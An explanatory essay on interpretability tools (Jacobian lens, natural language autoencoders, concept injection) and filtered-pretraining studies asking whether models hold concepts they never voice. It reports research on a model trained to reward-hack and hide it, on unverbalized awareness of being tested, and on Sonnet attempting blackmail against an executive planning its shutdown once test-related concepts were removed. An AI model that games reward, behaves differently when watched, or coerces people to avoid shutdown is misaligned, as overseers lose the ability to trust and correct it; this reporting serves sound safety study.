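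Some gaps may be unavoidable with this method. If two features always occur together in the data, training to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A dictionary trained on texts in which every thunderstorm had both thunder and lightning might have one feature for the pair. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that ordinary sparse autoencoders also have trouble with concepts whose directions overlap, and related concepts are probably the most likely to overlap. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers do not yet understand well whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn can be recovered uniquely.

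The opposite mistake is to trust a feature's name. Researchers usually choose the name by looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly, which may not be typical of all the texts that activate it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A tool such as a natural language autoencoder, which puts an activation into words, can suggest a different description, but someone still has to check it. Even a well-named feature may not show what the model can do or is doing. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, and warned that knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and that both are different from actually lying.

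### Features that belong to no one language

Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages. Some also respond to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on text. A feature that is active for an English description, a Japanese one and a photograph can't simply represent an English word. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn a concept from images or from one language even if another of its languages has no word for it.

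Features for Python code carried over to some extent to Java, a related programming language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers found only one code feature, for errors, that clearly worked across many programming languages. They expected more abstract features to be shared more widely, and this is reasonable but rests on very few cases. They also give examples of multilingual features rather than a count, so we can't tell from their study what share of the model's features depends on a particular language.

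A shared feature also doesn't show that a model can have a concept without a word for it, because most of the obvious examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have a name in every language involved. A better test would use a category that only one of the languages names, such as the Chinese *tiáowèipǐn*, which includes salt, pepper and soy sauce. Researchers could look for a feature that responds to the Chinese word across many contexts, then give the model English sentences about these seasonings and about other groceries. If the feature responded to the seasonings but not the other groceries, and removing it changed how the model grouped them in English, the model would be using the category in a language that has no single word for it. Researchers could also test the feature on a photograph of seasonings in unlabelled jars.

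## Tools that translate activations into words

Probes and sparse autoencoders need a person to supply the words. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods whose output is already in words. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few short paragraphs. Both methods have found concepts in Claude's activations that Claude did not write down, but they can also miss concepts, sometimes because the tool has no word for them.

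### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is a quick way to get words out of a middle layer. It applies the model's last step there, as Cywiński and colleagues did with the Taboo models. It often produces nonsense in earlier layers, because a model doesn't represent a concept the same way at every depth. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues correct for this by measuring how a small change in an activation affects what the model writes from that point on.

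Suppose someone slightly changes the activation *h* at one layer and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, *z*, at that position and every later one. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each number in *z* changes for a small change in each number in *h*. In a single text, it mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever the model was using the concept for at the time. The researchers therefore averaged it over about 1,000 texts:

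*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all texts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation from that layer, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual last step:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the result, *W* turns it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends, on average, to make the model write at some point. A concept that the lens detects is verbalizable, meaning the model represents it in a form it tends to put into words, even if it never does so in this text.

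For example, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens's output at the middle layers. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails to read them.

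Every token has a lens vector, which is its row in the matrix *W* *J*. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a combination of enough lens vectors could produce any activation at all. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few lens vectors can produce:

*x* = Σ *aᵢ vᵢ*, where no *aᵢ* is negative and at most *k* of them are above zero

Usually, *k* is at most 25. The J-space part of an activation is the point of this kind nearest to the activation. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer.

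### What the J-space is for

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part matters by removing one concept's lens vector from the activations and adding the same amount of another's, leaving everything else unchanged. When Sonnet had chosen soccer as its sport, swapping in "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

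The researchers tested whether other directions in the activations would have worked as well. They built a representation of each concept without using the lens, split it into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item reached the top five | Two-step questions: new answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
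| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming test and about 10 to 15% in the two-step questions, yet it produced most of the effect. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, the success rate for the remaining part fell to zero in the naming test and 6% in the two-step questions.

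The researchers then looked for tasks that don't depend on the J-space. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language as the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

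Line length is an even clearer example of the difference. Claude can continue a text with short lines and break each line in about the right place, so it must keep track of how long the lines are. While it did this, the lens showed almost no number tokens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. Someone who had looked only while Claude was continuing the text might have concluded that it wasn't tracking length. Similarly, Claude correctly supplied an adjective where the sentence needed one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was about parts of speech.

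A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. It is better evidence that the model isn't preparing to report it or reason with it in a new way. The results of removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position fit this account. The strongest version of the removal cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected the model's ability to judge sentiment or find an answer in a passage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too strong, because the model kept much more of its accuracy on school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps.

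### Objections and further tests

The title of the paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes running in parallel and a small shared store that makes some information available to all of them. Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the work a landmark but raise several objections. (Whether Claude has experiences is a separate question, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.)

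In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and an early draft of the paper had not shown this for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it matched one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active tokens was a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in mind. But many of those tokens are near-synonyms, and when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, with one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the brain's workspace depends on signals looping back through the same circuits. That objection still stands, though they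 accept that a model's successive layers might do a similar job.

The most useful test for judging missing words came out of this exchange. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When the researchers removed the lens vector for the implied country from the earlier workspace layers, Claude could still name that country, but it failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. Claude apparently needed the concept to keep the word out of its answer. If the same is true of the Taboo models, their success at avoiding the secret word is evidence that they have the concept.

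Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote another of the invited comments, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. He finds the experiments on multi-step reasoning convincing, but considers the lens a rough approximation to the model's working memory that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. One worry is that the vector for "France" might resemble the one for "Paris", so that swapping "France" changes the capital the model names without any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues had checked this and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which resemblance alone would not explain. But when Nanda reproduced the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the objection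 may still apply there.

It is also unclear how often the lens reveals more than the text does. A commenter on Nanda's review used the lens to detect when a version of Qwen 2.5 7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based only on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens may be even harder to use on small models. One forum post about GPT-2, a model from 2019, is titled *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space varies with a model's size.

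### A concept without a token

The basic lens has a vector for each token, but none for words or phrases that span several tokens. "Blackmail" is not a single token for Claude, so the lens shows only "black". "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to combine.

A toy case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that activations contain only two numbers, that the lens vector for "mother" is (1, 0) and that the one for "uncle" is (0, 1). A model reads about someone's mother's brother, and its activation is (1, 1). Leaving aside the rescaling step, a token's score is its vector multiplied by the activation, number by number, and added up:

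- mother: 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1
- uncle: 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1

The two words each get 50%, and the concept "mother's brother" never appears. A text about a mother having lunch with her husband's brother could produce the same output.

In that version, the activation might not distinguish the two situations. Now suppose the activation has a third number for the relationship, so that it is (1, 1, 1) for the mother's brother and (1, 1, 0) for the lunch. The lens vectors become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and both words still score 1 in both cases. The lens output is therefore the same, even though the model can tell the cases apart and a probe could easily find the third number. Someone who concluded from the lens that the model can't distinguish the cases would make the same mistake as someone who hears an English speaker say "uncle" and concludes that she doesn't know which side of the family he is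 on.

Adding a vector for the whole phrase, such as (0, 0, 1), would fix this, because it scores 1 for the mother's brother and 0 for the lunch. Gurnee and colleagues tried something similar, which they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for all the other words and adjusted for how activations normally vary. This lens shows "blackmail" in full. Swapping its Tchaikovsky vector with its Beethoven vector also changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while swapping the vectors for the first token of each name did not.

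But this method can find a word only if someone has already put it on the list. Another version, the oracle lens, trains a model to generate its own phrases. Applied to the activations at the end of an email in a blackmail scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". Its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the rescaled activations. It still can't name a concept that no short phrase captures.

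The limited vocabulary also makes failed experiments hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in questions that used them in different ways, such as asking for a country's capital or its main language. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for their tokens. Nanda makes a similar point about the number 22. Many models split it into two digits, so the lens has no vector for it, but a model that uses 22 as an intermediate result probably has a direction for it.

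### Natural language autoencoders

A description in ordinary sentences could express "mother's brother" without any special vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model for this. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

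*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*d*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *d* is the verbalizer's description of it, and *R*(*d*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from *d*. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The researchers convert the error into a share of variance explained:

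1 − *L* ÷ average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the error that remained was 20 to 40% of what guessing the average would give.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both copies on these lists. This training alone explained 30 to 40% of the variance. The descriptions therefore start out as one model's guesses about another, and they keep the style of those guesses throughout training.

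The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to search the training data. There they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

In a more formal test, AI agents had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder found the underlying motive 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. The result depended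 on which layer the autoencoder read. When it was trained on activations from about halfway through the model, its descriptions mentioned the scoring systems. When it was trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual quirks but never the scoring systems, so anyone who used only that layer would have missed the concept that explained the quirks.

### What accurate rebuilding can vouch for

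The descriptions often contain invented details. When Opus 4.6 read a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description named a historical source for a text on Korean history, though the text didn't mention that source.

Training doesn't reliably remove such details, because the loss depends only on the reconstructed activation. Suppose a text is about the Joseon dynasty, and its description wrongly lists King Jungjong, one of the dynasty's kings, as mentioned in the text. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation for "Joseon dynasty" as for "King Jungjong", the false description gets nearly the same reward as an accurate one.

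Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could use the reconstructor to identify false claims by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while the rebuilding improved, which suggests that accurate rebuilding is not evidence that each claim is true. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims recurring at several positions in the text were more likely to be true.

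If the activation can be rebuilt accurately from the description, the description as a whole carries a good deal of information about it. In principle, that information could be in a private code between the two copies, such as the order of the paragraphs. But shuffling the points, rewording them or translating them into French reduced the accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

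A concept missing from the description may still be present in the activation, because the description leaves part of the activation unexplained. The model also may not use the concepts that the description mentions. The verbalizer, which writes the description, is a capable language model, and it might draw conclusions from an activation that the original model never drew.

Editing a description gives better evidence that the model uses the concepts it names. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description of the carrot couplet. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's original activation. Claude's second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded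 even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The second result is stronger because the edit didn't contain the answer.

### Suspicions that Claude did not voice

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same suspicion in transcripts where Claude didn't mention it. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as aware of the test if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions.

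By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never voiced suspicion.

The comparison with claude.ai exaggerates the contrast a little, because most people there aren't asking Claude to fix a large codebase. Anthropic's coding sessions are a closer match. The grader flagged 2 of 50 (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, but that is still well below 26%.

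The 26% is the share of responses with at least one flagged description, so it doesn't measure how sure Claude was or how much of the time it thought about being tested. If flags were independent, a response with 50 descriptions would have a 26% chance of at least one flag even if only 0.6% of descriptions were flagged (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). The measure can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. In a blackmail test, it showed less awareness than Claude had written, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

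Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, where it changes as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they pushed them away. A critic could still say that Claude had recognised the writing style of a test without this affecting what it did.

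Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that the concepts the lens detects affect behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar tokens, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). The share of runs in which it wrote that this was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

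Nanda points out that the removal may only have stopped Sonnet from writing words like "test", and that this may have changed the rest of its reasoning. The original runs allow a rough check. In about 52 of them, Sonnet never wrote that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of these. If not writing it were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. This suggests that the removal did more than stop Sonnet from writing those words, although the runs came from just six prompts and may not be independent.

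Claude can also have an objection that it doesn't voice. The researchers asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. The token "BUT" ranked high in the lens at that point, much higher than when they made Sonnet pick the option it preferred. Yet in 88% of cases, Sonnet went on to argue for the option it had been given.

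### Asking the model what it notices

In all these cases, nobody knows for certain which concepts were in the model's activations. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a concept there themselves. They add the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations while the model is working on something else. They tell the model that someone may have injected a thought and ask whether it detects one.

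Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the best-known version of this experiment in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3% by the rule of three.

These rates make a report much more informative than a denial. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has injected a concept. If Opus reports and names one, the probability rises to at least 87%, even with a false-alarm rate of 3%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 44%, because it also reports nothing in 80% of the trials with an injection.

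Gurnee and colleagues used a variant that can't measure false alarms, because they wrote the start of the model's reply to say that it had noticed a thought. The model only had to name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a lens vector while the model read the question, it named the right concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning" did not make the model write the word earlier in its reply, so the injection was not simply making the word more likely everywhere.

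Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and the researchers also switched off the 1% of them that do most to carry J-space content. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The model's reports therefore depend on a particular route through the network, and the model may fail to report a concept that doesn't reach that route.

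Pranav Viswanath describes a direct test of this in a forum comment. He split concepts into their J-space part and the rest, and injected each separately. When he injected only the rest, the model named the concept 0% of the time, while an autoencoder's descriptions named it nearly 100% of the time. When he joined the J-space part of one concept to the rest of another, the model named only the first, while the autoencoder's descriptions named both. The result is informal, and a strong artificial signal is probably easier to describe than a concept that arises while a model reads ordinary text. If it holds up, a model can sincerely deny noticing a concept that another tool can read from the same activation.

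## Models trained without the words for a concept

In all these experiments, the model's training text included the words for the concepts that researchers looked for. Claude's training text contained the word "spider" many times, so finding the concept in an activation can't show whether a model could acquire it without the word. To test this, researchers can use filtered pretraining, in which they remove chosen words, constructions or topics from a body of text, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on all of the text. If the filtered model still passes a test of the concept, it didn't need the removed text to acquire the concept. If only the other model passes, the filtered model failed because that text was missing.

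Researchers have more control in these experiments than in any study of people. They can hold almost everything except the word constant and search all of the model's training text. The Pirahã differ from English speakers in much more than number words, and it would be unethical to raise a child without the word "nine" to see what happened. But a filter may miss some of the text it should remove, and it always removes some of the surrounding text along with the word.

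### Grammar without examples

Most of this research is about grammar, because a program can find a construction more reliably than it can find an idea. One such construction is "a beautiful five days", which English speakers say even though "a" normally needs a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small models on 100 million words of English, meant to be comparable to what a person encounters while growing up. They then tested whether each model scored a correct phrase higher than all four damaged versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would pass this test (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of the time.

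Models trained on the full text scored about 70%. The researchers then removed all 2,448 examples of the construction that their search had found and trained new models, which scored 47%. The search may have missed a few examples, since it found 17 of 18 in a sample the researchers had checked by hand. To test how much missed examples could matter, they left 300 examples of a scrambled version in the text, and their conclusions didn't change.

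The filtered models apparently learned from related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need", where a plural noun also behaves like a singular one. When the researchers removed these phrases as well, the probability the models gave to unseen examples of the construction fell by 36.5% on average. Removing the same amount of other text lowered it much less. The researchers also trained models on text in which they had scrambled every phrase like "a beautiful five days" into something like "five beautiful a days". Those models scored only 37% on the scrambled pattern despite having seen it many times, because the rest of the English text did not help them learn it.

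A phrase like "let alone" carries more meaning. Someone who says "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black sunglasses" implies that the black ones cost more. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 100 million words, in which "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times. They tested the models on three rules about where the phrase can go, including that it normally needs a negative like "couldn't". To test its meaning, they followed the sunglasses sentence with a statement about which pair was more expensive. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

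| Removed from the training text | Needs a negative | Can't join two full clauses | Can't follow "It is..." | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone" and similar phrases | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| Those, plus "more than" and "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Every sentence with "let" or "alone" | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

The models learned the grammar of "let alone" almost perfectly but did not learn its meaning. Their score of 4.9% was so low because a model had to be right with the colours both ways round. A model that ignored "let alone" and tended to judge the black pair more expensive would be right one way and wrong the other, and would score zero. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% on a multiple-choice version, so the items were not unreasonable. It would have been wrong to infer from the small models' correct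 placement of the phrase that they had the idea behind it.

The test sentences behind the last row of the table contained "let" and "alone", which the filter had removed from these models' training data. The models' failure on two of the rules therefore may not mean that they needed those words to learn the rules. Scivetti and colleagues may be right in suggesting that models normally build on what they have learned about each word elsewhere, but a person who had never seen either word might also fail the test, whatever they understood about comparisons. A test for a concept has to avoid the words that the filter removed, because otherwise a failure may show only that the model didn't understand the wording.

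### Which sentences do the teaching

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related phrases might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for helpful sentences without guessing, using a method that estimates how a model would change if one sentence had been missing from its training text:

change in *f* without sentence *i* ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *gᵢ*

*f* measures how bad the model is at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and *N* is the number of training sentences. The vector *gᵢ* is the direction of parameter change that most quickly worsens the model's prediction of sentence *i*, *q* is the direction that most quickly increases *f*, and *H* corrects for the shape of the training loss. If *gᵢ* and *q* point roughly the same way, removing sentence *i* from training would make the model worse at preferring grammatical sentences.

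The researchers tested 15 grammatical patterns using about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, identified the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained new models without those 60,000. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Five patterns were common enough to also test removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, which lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences that didn't. The influential sentences tended to share part of the pattern's structure, and shared vocabulary explained little of the effect.

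The estimates are approximate, so the retraining matters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models trained with up to 5.6 billion tokens, whereas earlier filtering studies of grammar had used 100 million or fewer. They found that the sentences it picks out are usually relevant but often don't contain the property being studied. They also cite a less encouraging study by Oba and colleagues, who put made-up words into the training text. The models learned how to use a made-up word from sentences that showed its use directly, but not from sentences that only implied it.

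*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that filtering had no consistent effect across patterns and models. Models even got better at forming questions after the researchers removed the direct examples, perhaps because those examples were complicated sentences and the remaining text was easier to learn from. So a change in a filtered model's score may be due to something the filter removed by accident.

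These are small models learning grammar, and a grammatical pattern is only a modest concept. But the results make it likely that a model can often learn a distinction whose name it has never read, if its training text contains plenty of closely related material. A word's absence from the training text is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the concept when related ideas are absent too.

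### Models that stop in the past

Old books already leave out later concepts, so nobody has to filter them out. Nobody in 1900 wrote about transistors, so a model trained on text from before then would be missing the word, any description of a transistor and most of what people later said about it. Such a model would be in roughly the same position as a person who had never encountered a transistor.

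Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. One aim was to test whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. They put a few working Python functions in the prompt, asked for a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Every correct solution they produced was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

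In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say that this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". It may, but a model that made this change at random in one attempt out of 50 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model makes the same change when the change is wrong.

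Even if the model understood the problem, it had not invented a concept unknown in 1930, since ciphers were ancient by then and telegraph clerks had been decoding messages for decades. The model had to express an old idea in a notation it had just seen for the first time, with examples to copy. As with other kinds of elicitation, the prompt may have supplied part of what the test was supposed to measure.

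Levine and colleagues trained a model of the same design as Talkie on modern web pages, using the same amount of computing. The modern model does better than Talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halves the gap on average, and the two models are similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Bad scanning probably causes some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. A historical model may therefore fail a test because the text it was trained on was full of misread letters.

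Talkie does better than its twin, however, on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions written from books published between 1831 and 1930, and scored them on whether they gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie got 44% of the knowledge and inference questions right, and its twin got 34%. On filling in missing phrases and sentences, talkie scored 40% and its twin 18%. Some of talkie's apparent ignorance on modern tests must come from the tests' modern style and subject matter.

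Talkie's training text also contains some knowledge from after 1930, because libraries sometimes misdate documents and publishers add new introductions to old books. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version had a further modern influence, since Levine and colleagues used two recent Claude models to help train it. After this training, the 7-billion version spoke in listicles. Researchers have to rule out these leaks before concluding that talkie worked out a later concept itself.

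Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the model's token list from the old text alone. When they trained it to answer questions, they limited each answer to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". They then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern model's probabilities changed little across the period. This is good evidence that the filter mostly worked for well-known events, but the test would not detect a few stray sentences about an obscure invention.

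In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a smaller model (1.2 billion parameters) on texts from 1800 to 1875. When they asked it about a computer, it described a "hypertrophied lung". They treat answers like this as Victorian analogies for things Victorians had never seen, and so as evidence of how the period organised its ideas.

This answer is hard to explain except as a mistake. The word "computer" already existed, and meant a person who does calculations, so the model may well have read it. Victorian readers could also have learned about a programmable calculating machine from accounts of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed but never built. A model that had learned either idea would have had a better answer than "lung". Luo and colleagues gave the TimeCapsule model a set of school science questions, most of which offer four choices, and it got 30% right.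 A model that weak may also give strange answers about machines Victorians knew well, such as steam engines, so it would make sense to test it on those before treating this answer as evidence of Victorian thought.

A fairer test would describe something modern in period language and ask what follows from the description. For instance, a researcher could describe a machine that carries out any written list of arithmetical steps and ask whether it could play draughts. The reply would be informative whether or not the word "computer" appeared in the model's training data.

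### An object missing from the captions

A model can also have a concept in one part and be unable to use it in another. A typical vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, uses an adapter to join an existing vision model to an existing language model. The adapter learns from pictures paired with text to turn the vision model's activations into something the language model can use. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) removed a concept from those pairs. The combined model then failed to recognise the concept, although the vision model and the language model each already had it.

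The reason is easiest to see when the adapter is linear, as it often is. Suppose the vision model represents a zebra as a horse plus stripes:

*v*(zebra) = *v*(horse) + *v*(stripes)

The adapter *T* has learned from captions to turn the vision model's horse into the language model's horse, *w*(horse), and likewise for stripes. Because *T* is linear, it must turn the zebra into

*T*(*v*(zebra)) = *w*(horse) + *w*(stripes)

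If the language model also represents a zebra as that sum, the combined model will recognise zebras without having seen a captioned picture of one. If it represents zebras differently, perhaps because texts about zebras are mostly about Africa and lions, the adapter will map pictures of zebras to the wrong representation. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear adapter can translate every concept correctly only if every such sum that holds for pictures also holds for words.

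The researchers tested language and vision models on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Language models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time. Some of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to recognise from a few photographs, so the vision models were at a slight disadvantage. The researchers expect the mismatch between vision and language models to persist in larger models, because pictures and text contain different information. They may be right, but when a commercial model is trained on billions of captioned pictures, the captions will leave out few ordinary objects.

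A person can be in a similar position with "aglet". She may have read the word and remember that it has something to do with shoes, and she has seen thousands of aglets, but she has never connected the two. If someone points at the tip of her shoelace and asks what it is called, she won't know. It would be odd to say that she lacks the concept, since she can pick out the tips of shoelaces. The combined model's failure is similarly poor evidence of what its parts can do, and testing each part separately would show this.

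### A model that has never read about consciousness

The best-known proposal for filtered pretraining concerns consciousness. Language models sometimes say that they have experiences, but they are trained on a vast amount of text by people who say the same. According to *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI described an experiment in a 2023 podcast and credited it to his colleague Ilya Sutskever. The experiment is to train a model on text that never mentions consciousness and see whether the model describes anything like it anyway. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results from a language model trained this way.

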